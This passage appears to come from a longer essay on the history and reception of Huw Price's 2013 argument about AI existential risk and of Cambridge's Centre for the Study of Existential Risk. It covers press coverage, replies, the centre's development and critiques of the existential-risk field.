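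Price's reply to this kind of objection became more careful within a few months. In July he and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. By October he accepted that time and money are finite, but argued that studying near and distant risks together would waste less of both, because the same regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and decisions made now may limit later choices. This argument works well where the risks overlap, as when criminals might use today's language models to develop weapons. It does not help a funder choose between a study of biased software and a study of superintelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends spending most time and energy on the more urgent risks while making sure that policymakers understand the existential one. Price could accept that, because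 in 2013 he was asking for a research centre, not most of the budget.

### Asteroids and demons

If a big enough disaster deserves attention at almost any probability, then anything frightening enough may seem to deserve it. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, took up this problem in a 2012 post on the blog Practical Ethics, prompted by press coverage of the Cambridge project. If a large asteroid might hit the Earth and experts disagreed widely about the odds, most people would pay astronomers to find out. But hardly anyone would pay for research into whether summoning demons could destroy humanity, although that would be just as bad. Most people think the danger of nuclear war is understood well enough that researchers should work on reducing it.

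Sandberg proposes that the effort spent checking a claim should be proportional to how likely it is to be true, how much it would matter, and how much later effort the check could save. By this standard, the asteroid deserves study but the demons do not. Many people group AI with the demons, and Sandberg thinks they often do so because of a "silliness heuristic", dismissing a claim because it sounds absurd or because they would look foolish discussing it. The heuristic is useful because most claims that sound silly are silly. But people learn what sounds silly from past experience, which is a poor guide to unprecedented technology.

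Someone who puts AI in the same category as demons will want a better reason to reconsider than a warning about bias. Price's argument from the brain provides one, whereas nobody has evidence of even a weak demon. The low bar for attention therefore applies only when there is some independent reason to think that a danger could exist and some way of investigating it.

It is harder to decide how small a risk must be before it can be ignored. A comment below Sandberg's post considers ignoring risks smaller than 1 in 7 billion a year, because even a risk of killing everybody would then amount to less than one expected death a year. But people make mistakes far more often than that. Even with three independent arguments, each 99.9 per cent certain, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion, several times the proposed limit.

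Price recognises a related objection called Pascal's mugging, in which someone controls other people's decisions by threatening them with an enormous but very improbable harm. He replies that we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are "very far from tiny". This answers the objection, but it also makes the slogan largely unnecessary, because nobody needs a special rule to take a risk of several per cent seriously. The survey he cites for those probabilities polled people working on the long-term risks of AI, who presumably chose that work because they already thought the risk was large.

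### Study and costly precautions

If a 1 in 10 million chance were enough to raise an alarm, nearly every alarm would be false. This is tolerable if a few researchers look into each alarm, but not if each one leads to a ban. The case for strict precautions therefore needs much better evidence than the case for study.

In March 2023, many AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Suppose that such a pause delayed new medical treatments and a million people died as a result. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. If future generations count as well, as many utilitarians believe, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Two people who agree about the odds can therefore disagree about the pause because they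 disagree about whether future generations count.

Price does not always distinguish the case for study from the case for precaution. In the passage on aviation, he switches between the level of risk that people should accept and the level they should take seriously. If 1 in 10 million were the highest acceptable risk, people would have to stop building advanced AI until someone proved it as safe as an airline flight. The 2013 essay does not support such a drastic step. Study is worth funding only if the results could change what people do, so the essay assumes that some precaution might turn out to be worthwhile, but it leaves open which.

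### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

Price has also applied this reasoning to a possible benefit. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a simple experiment at room temperature had produced more heat than any chemical process could explain, and attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most scientists came to regard "cold fusion" as pseudoscience. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) argues that the subject fell into a reputation trap. Scientists who take it seriously risk their own standing, so few examine the newer evidence, and the subject's bad name persists. Price thought even a 5 per cent chance of success would justify serious attention, because missing a clean source of energy would be a far greater loss than a failed investigation.

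The biologist Jerry Coyne disagreed in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He thought scientists ignored cold fusion because repeated attempts to replicate it had failed and nobody had detected the gamma rays it should produce. If it had any credibility, he argued, there would be the opposite of a reputation trap, since the first person to confirm it would win a Nobel Prize. This argument is weak because a Nobel rewards only those who succeed, and a young scientist who would lose their reputation just for trying might sensibly stay away if the chance of failure were 95 per cent. Coyne's stronger point is that for every neglected Galileo there are a great many cranks. Price concedes that most fringe proposals fail, and he is not sure how to make science more open to them without letting in too many bad ones.

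Price's own record with cold fusion is a reason for caution. He bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years at least one of two inventors would have fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In 2019 three physicists ruled against him, although they were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved attention. A Google-funded research programme also found no evidence of cold fusion. Yet in 2022 Price was at least 80 per cent confident in a Japanese company's claim that it had produced large amounts of unexplained heat. Losing the bets does not refute the low bar for investigation, since an idea with a 5 per cent chance of being right should turn out wrong nineteen times out of twenty. But someone who investigates an idea because so much is at stake can come to believe it on rather weak evidence, and the same could happen to people who study disasters.

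The idea of the reputation trap grew out of a worry that Price raised at the end of the 2013 essay. He observed that many people leave their seat belts off in taxis because they are optimists, because caution is not cool or, if they are sufficiently English, because they do not want to hurt the driver's feelings. He suspected that worrying about catastrophe had a similar image problem. He had already met it in Cambridge, where some of the staff arranging Tallinn's lecture in February 2012 feared that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. That spring he told Rees that people regarded some of the proposed centre's subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said that this was why the project was important, because serious risks might be going unexamined as a result.

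The founders decided to use the reputations of Cambridge and of their "distinguished supporters and collaborators" to counter embarrassment about the subject. This helps explain why they were recruiting eminent advisers, who came to include the physicist Stephen Hawking, before the centre had a research programme. The approach was sensible, because people cannot assess a danger they are ashamed to discuss. But it relies on association, just as the trap does, and a physicist's fame is not evidence about AI. Sandberg also doubted that status protects anyone from the silliness heuristic, and thought important people were often more afraid than others of looking foolish. He preferred to lead an audience slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, though he admitted that this might take a lifetime. Price believes the centre's work may have helped make AI risk respectable, especially in the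 early years, but he finds its influence hard to separate from other influences that had the same effect.

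## How the essay and the centre were received, and what the centre became

Most people who heard of the centre first heard of it in November 2012, two months before Price's essay, as a story about killer robots. Hui (2012) reported on it for the Associated Press in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, published on the day of the university's announcement. Price told Hui that people tended to think the concern "flakey", but that dismissing it was dangerous when nobody knew how serious the risks were or how soon they might arise. He compared machines that pursue their own goals to humans, who have endangered other animals by using up the resources those animals live on. The report was fairly sober, apart from a mention of HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*.

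Other outlets were less restrained. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and reported that the scientists had warned against dismissing a "potential robot uprising", a phrase Price had not used to Hui. The BBC's list of what the centre would study (biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change) includes neither robots nor AI. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described planned research into a robot takeover "Terminator style", and a writer at Grist found it comforting that the robots would probably kill Price first.

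A reader of LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years, went through 16 of the stories. According to the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist's story left out film robots entirely. That story, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), opens by assuring readers that the end is not nigh and lists nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change alongside robots. The 16 stories were not a random sample, but they included stories from some of the largest outlets.

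The founders had sought the attention. In the same thread a man named Sean, very probably Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, called the coverage a deliberate "media splash". He worked at Bostrom's research centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He wrote that the Cambridge centre had no employees yet and was still gathering seed money. He also wrote that he had no official role at the Cambridge centre, so Hebden's date of November 2012 for his arrival may be a little early.

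The comparison between death by AI and death by cancer was also circulating by then. The Register, a technology news site, reported Price as saying that Tallinn sometimes felt more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. One of the headlines that Sandberg collected in his post about the project, *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, was "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", which turned Tallinn's occasional feeling about his own death into a factual claim about everyone's. Price's essay opens with a milder version, in which the two risks are equal.

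Some of the scepticism was more thoughtful. A columnist at net.wars (2012) took part in a radio discussion prompted by the news and regretted that the discussion was about killer robots, since synthetic biology seemed much more immediately dangerous. Nearly everyone on the programme agreed that there was too little evidence to predict when machines might threaten humanity. Price could have agreed, because his case for studying the risk starts from that uncertainty.

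### Replies to the essay

The essay attracted much less notice than the announcement. Philosophers do not seem to have published any sustained reply to it, and most surviving responses are blog posts and forum comments.

Readers on LessWrong found little in the essay that was new to them, but in *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* they were pleased with where it had appeared and what it left out. One called it one of the only mainstream articles to show an understanding that an AI can be dangerous without being malicious, and gave Price most credit for not mentioning the Terminator or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Price probably left them out deliberately, given the headlines in November. Another reader proposed the IKEA factory as a successor to "Clippy", the forum's nickname for the paperclip maximizer.

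The same readers despaired of the comments below the article on the newspaper's site. They thought the commenters were intelligent but unwilling to engage with the argument, and one reader complained that commenters kept saying technology makes people lose their humanity. Members urged each other to post there, arguing that this was how public opinion formed. These readers already agreed with Price, and they quoted very little of what they were complaining about.

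On 30 January, Eyal Dechter, who was building AI himself, replied in *Is AI scary?* (Dechter 2013), a post on a machine learning group's blog, that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent many months on an AI algorithm with something evolutionary about it, and felt that this made his pessimism about progress informed. He chose to respond to Price's argument from the brain. Months of struggling with an algorithm are good evidence that AI was hard to build in 2013, but much weaker evidence about the following decades, and they have no bearing on whether a machine that did work would be safe.

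The funniest response is an open letter to the centre, The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*. The writer is an English professor at a small college who studies superheroes, very probably Chris Gavaler. An index on the same site, published with Stabler's *Re(Dis)membering Pushead, The Cheerful Blasphemer*, credits Gavaler with a piece on Superman songs. The letter says that the centre's website went online "this winter", and it quotes a question about whether people would be humans living under superior machines, a possibility Price raises in his essay. It therefore probably dates from early 2013, after the essay, rather than from the first wave of press coverage.

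The professor's complaint is serious despite the jokes. The professor thinks that the founders talk about technology as if it were a rival species, and that this revives Victorian fears about evolution. H. G. Wells warned in 1891 of a "Coming Beast" that would sweep humanity away, and George Bernard Shaw looked forward to a Superman who would snap his fingers at human morals. The centre's reading list includes worries about humans merging with machines and losing their humanity, which remind the professor of old fears about racial mixing. But the professor expressly does not deny that the technologies could be as harmful as the founders suggest, and ends the letter by telling them to carry on.

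The complaint is fair about some of the language, but it doesn't weaken the argument about the dumb optimizer, which would be just as dangerous if nobody described it as a species.

### From a website to a university department

The founders gave the centre's first public lecture on 26 February 2014. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2014) advertised it as a free event at 17:30 in Lady Mitchell Hall, about how to bring "a fraction of humanity's talents" to bear on survival. Press coverage was becoming more respectful. Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* still opened by mentioning Hollywood, but then cited the 26 scientists who had signed up as advisers as a sign of how seriously people now took the subject.

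Research took longer. In April 2015 the centre still had no premises, and Hebden reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough from grants and individual donors for three postdoctoral researchers, who were due to arrive by that summer. In the meantime the centre held meetings. The German government's scientific attaché approached it in October 2013, which led to a joint meeting in September 2014 and then to workshops on biotechnology and flu.

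In early 2015 the centre had no research staff, but it held a seminar where the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biologist Derek Smith debated experiments that made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Lipsitch calculated that a year of such work in one laboratory carried an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths, because a virus was unlikely to escape but could kill more than a billion people if it did. He thought the work was too dangerous even if his estimate was a thousand times too high. Smith, who had co-authored one of the studies, replied that without such work nobody would know which mutations to watch for, or whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. The debate used the same style of reasoning as Price's essay, but it included a numerical risk estimate that could be disputed and a benefit to weigh against the risk, both of which the essay lacked.

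In 2016 the centre produced an offshoot, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities of AI as well as its dangers. Price became academic director of both centres. In *We need the best of human intelligence* (Price, 2016), he borrowed an image from Tallinn to explain why safety research alone was not enough. If humanity were setting off into space in a fleet of giant ships, the passengers would want the ships to be safe, but they would also want to know where the fleet was going.

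CSER meanwhile moved away from the essay's picture of existential risk. At the tenth-anniversary panel in 2021, according to CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred to ask how climate change might leave the world more vulnerable to other disasters, and said that asking how it could kill everyone was the wrong question. Rees wanted more work on climate outcomes that were perhaps less than 5 per cent likely but could be twenty times worse. A 5 per cent chance of an outcome twenty times as bad adds as much expected harm as the ordinary outcome would if it were certain, so a planner who ignores it may be leaving out half the expected harm.

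The centre's 24 publications of 2022 included a widely covered paper on huge volcanic eruptions, a danger that the 2013 essay had deliberately set aside. The Future of Life Institute lists them in *University of Cambridge* (2023), its summary of a $1,000,000 grant to the centre. The institute, an American charity concerned with AI and other large risks, had already paid for a five-year director's post, and according to the summary the centre could not have recruited anyone without that money. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over as director in July 2023 from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had held the post in the interim. Connelly was an interesting choice for a centre that warns of catastrophe because one of his books, as CSER (2023) noted in announcing the appointment, is a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion", which flourished when experts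 were predicting famines.

He stayed about a year and a half before Columbia made him a vice dean for AI. CSER advertised for his successor in *Director (Fixed term)* (2024). The job was for one year from January 2025, and any permanent post depended on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. Twelve years after the announcement, Cambridge had still not committed to paying for a director indefinitely. One of the new director's tasks was to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

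S. M. Amadae was directing the centre by mid-2025, when a job notice on Bright Network sought a part-time assistant to work with her on nuclear war and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the University of Cambridge's notice *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* advertised a further teaching and research post to start by September 2026. That notice calls the master's course popular and mentions several recent appointments. The centre has outlasted FHI, its older Oxford counterpart, partly by becoming a more ordinary university department with students to teach. AI is now one of its several subjects.

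### Did the centre make AI risk respectable?

In 2015 Price told Hebden that AI risk had become much more mainstream over the previous two years, "partly thanks to CSER". Tallinn made a similar claim in 2021, crediting part of the field's better reputation to a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its name. Both men were founders of the centre, and Price's evidence was mainly that attitudes had changed after it began speaking publicly.

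The centre's most concrete achievement was helping to organise a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The conference led to an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial, and thousands of AI researchers and others signed it. The publicity of 2012 must also have spread the term "existential risk". One LessWrong reader guessed that the number of people who knew it had doubled several times in a day.

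But much else happened in those two years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and even its opponents acknowledged its influence. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni blamed it for alarming news coverage. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to him in MIT Technology Review, disputed his criticism but agreed that the book had made an impact. Leading developers, including DeepMind's founders, had also begun to voice concern. In 2016 Price himself attributed the new urgency to progress in understanding intelligence and to the investment that followed once AI became useful, neither of which was CSER's doing.

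The larger change came in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares several polls that used its wording. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. By the time of these polls, ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do. People can also agree that the risk should be a priority without worrying about it most. In a survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of AI researchers worried most about existential risk.

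The centre probably made it easier for academics to take up the subject, especially before 2014, when there were few other places to do so. There is little reason to think the public debate of 2023 would have been very different without it. Its influence may be easier to see in other fields. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) credits CSER, FHI and their partners with making it harder for physicists to defend a risky experiment by saying that the chance of catastrophe is no worse than natural risks, as some at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once did. This is one paper's prediction, and nobody has yet tested it by using that argument to defend a new collider.

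### Criticism of the field

The most searching criticism came partly from inside the centre. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, published *Democratising Risk*, a long critique of the study of existential risk as a whole. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines three beliefs: that there is value in people becoming something more than human, that the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the effects of present choices on the very distant future matter more than almost anything else.

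These beliefs change the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk. One estimate the pair cite puts the number of future people at 10¹⁶, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If all of them count, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives on average, compared with 8,000 if only the eight billion people now alive count. The beliefs also affect what researchers classify as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, permanently failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, so a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

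Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They concede that a moral view isn't wrong because it is unpopular, but they object to letting an unusual view shape research and policy that affect everybody, particularly when it might seem to justify dangerous measures. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of the far future and to involve the public in decisions.

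Most of this criticism applies to Bostrom and his followers more than to Price, whose case for cheap research holds even if no one after his readers' grandchildren counts. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give reasons to prevent extinction, but argue that these reasons do not support putting the distant future above everything else. CSER had also been looking for alternatives. Its researcher Shahar Avin and others had proposed classifying disasters by which vital system they damage, how they spread and why people fail to stop them. At the anniversary panel, held the month the critique came out, the CSER biologist Lalitha Sundaram said that the field's methods had become more varied. Cremer and Kemp agreed that the field had grown more diverse, but found that the alternatives had little influence compared with Bostrom's definitions.

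The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods made a related complaint in *Calamity Theory* (2021), arguing that Bostrom's key terms are too narrow. Schuster agrees, however, in a piece for CAPAS, a Heidelberg centre for the study of apocalypse, that the risks need urgent study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes much further. It traces the AI safety movement to eugenics and argues that, because the movement reserves its concern for threats to humanity as a whole, harms to Black people never count as catastrophic enough to act on. A definition based on the survival of the species, such as Price's, does leave out harms to particular groups. But a centre can study one kind of harm without denying others, as a cancer institute does. The criticism is strongest where companies or governments adopt such a definition as their whole idea of safety.

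Other critics doubt the evidence. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), found a fragmented literature with many bold claims and little to support them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that if the leading arguments for AI risk are weak, the case for favouring speculative future threats over poverty or global health weakens too. Price could answer that thin evidence is why he asked for research. That answer was better in 2013 than it is now, since a field that has had more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars should have produced more than uncertainty. Both works discuss research on AI risk in general and do not cover CSER's studies of volcanoes and pandemics.

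The objection about donors concerns CSER most. Cremer and Kemp point out that much of the field's money came from technology fortunes, naming Tallinn, CSER's co-founder, and Elon Musk, a member of its advisory board. Musk's $10 million also launched the Future of Life Institute, which later paid for CSER's director. In *Democratising Risk*, as published in a 2024 anthology, Cremer and Kemp (2024) accuse the field of siding with elites who contribute to the risks it studies. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is an obvious example, although a person who fears AI might invest in a company to influence how it behaves. None of this proves that donors changed the centre's findings, and Kemp was on its staff when he published the criticism. But donors can shape a field without interfering in any single paper, by deciding which questions get money. CSER has had to raise the money for its own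 director's salary, so it is poorly placed to turn donors down.
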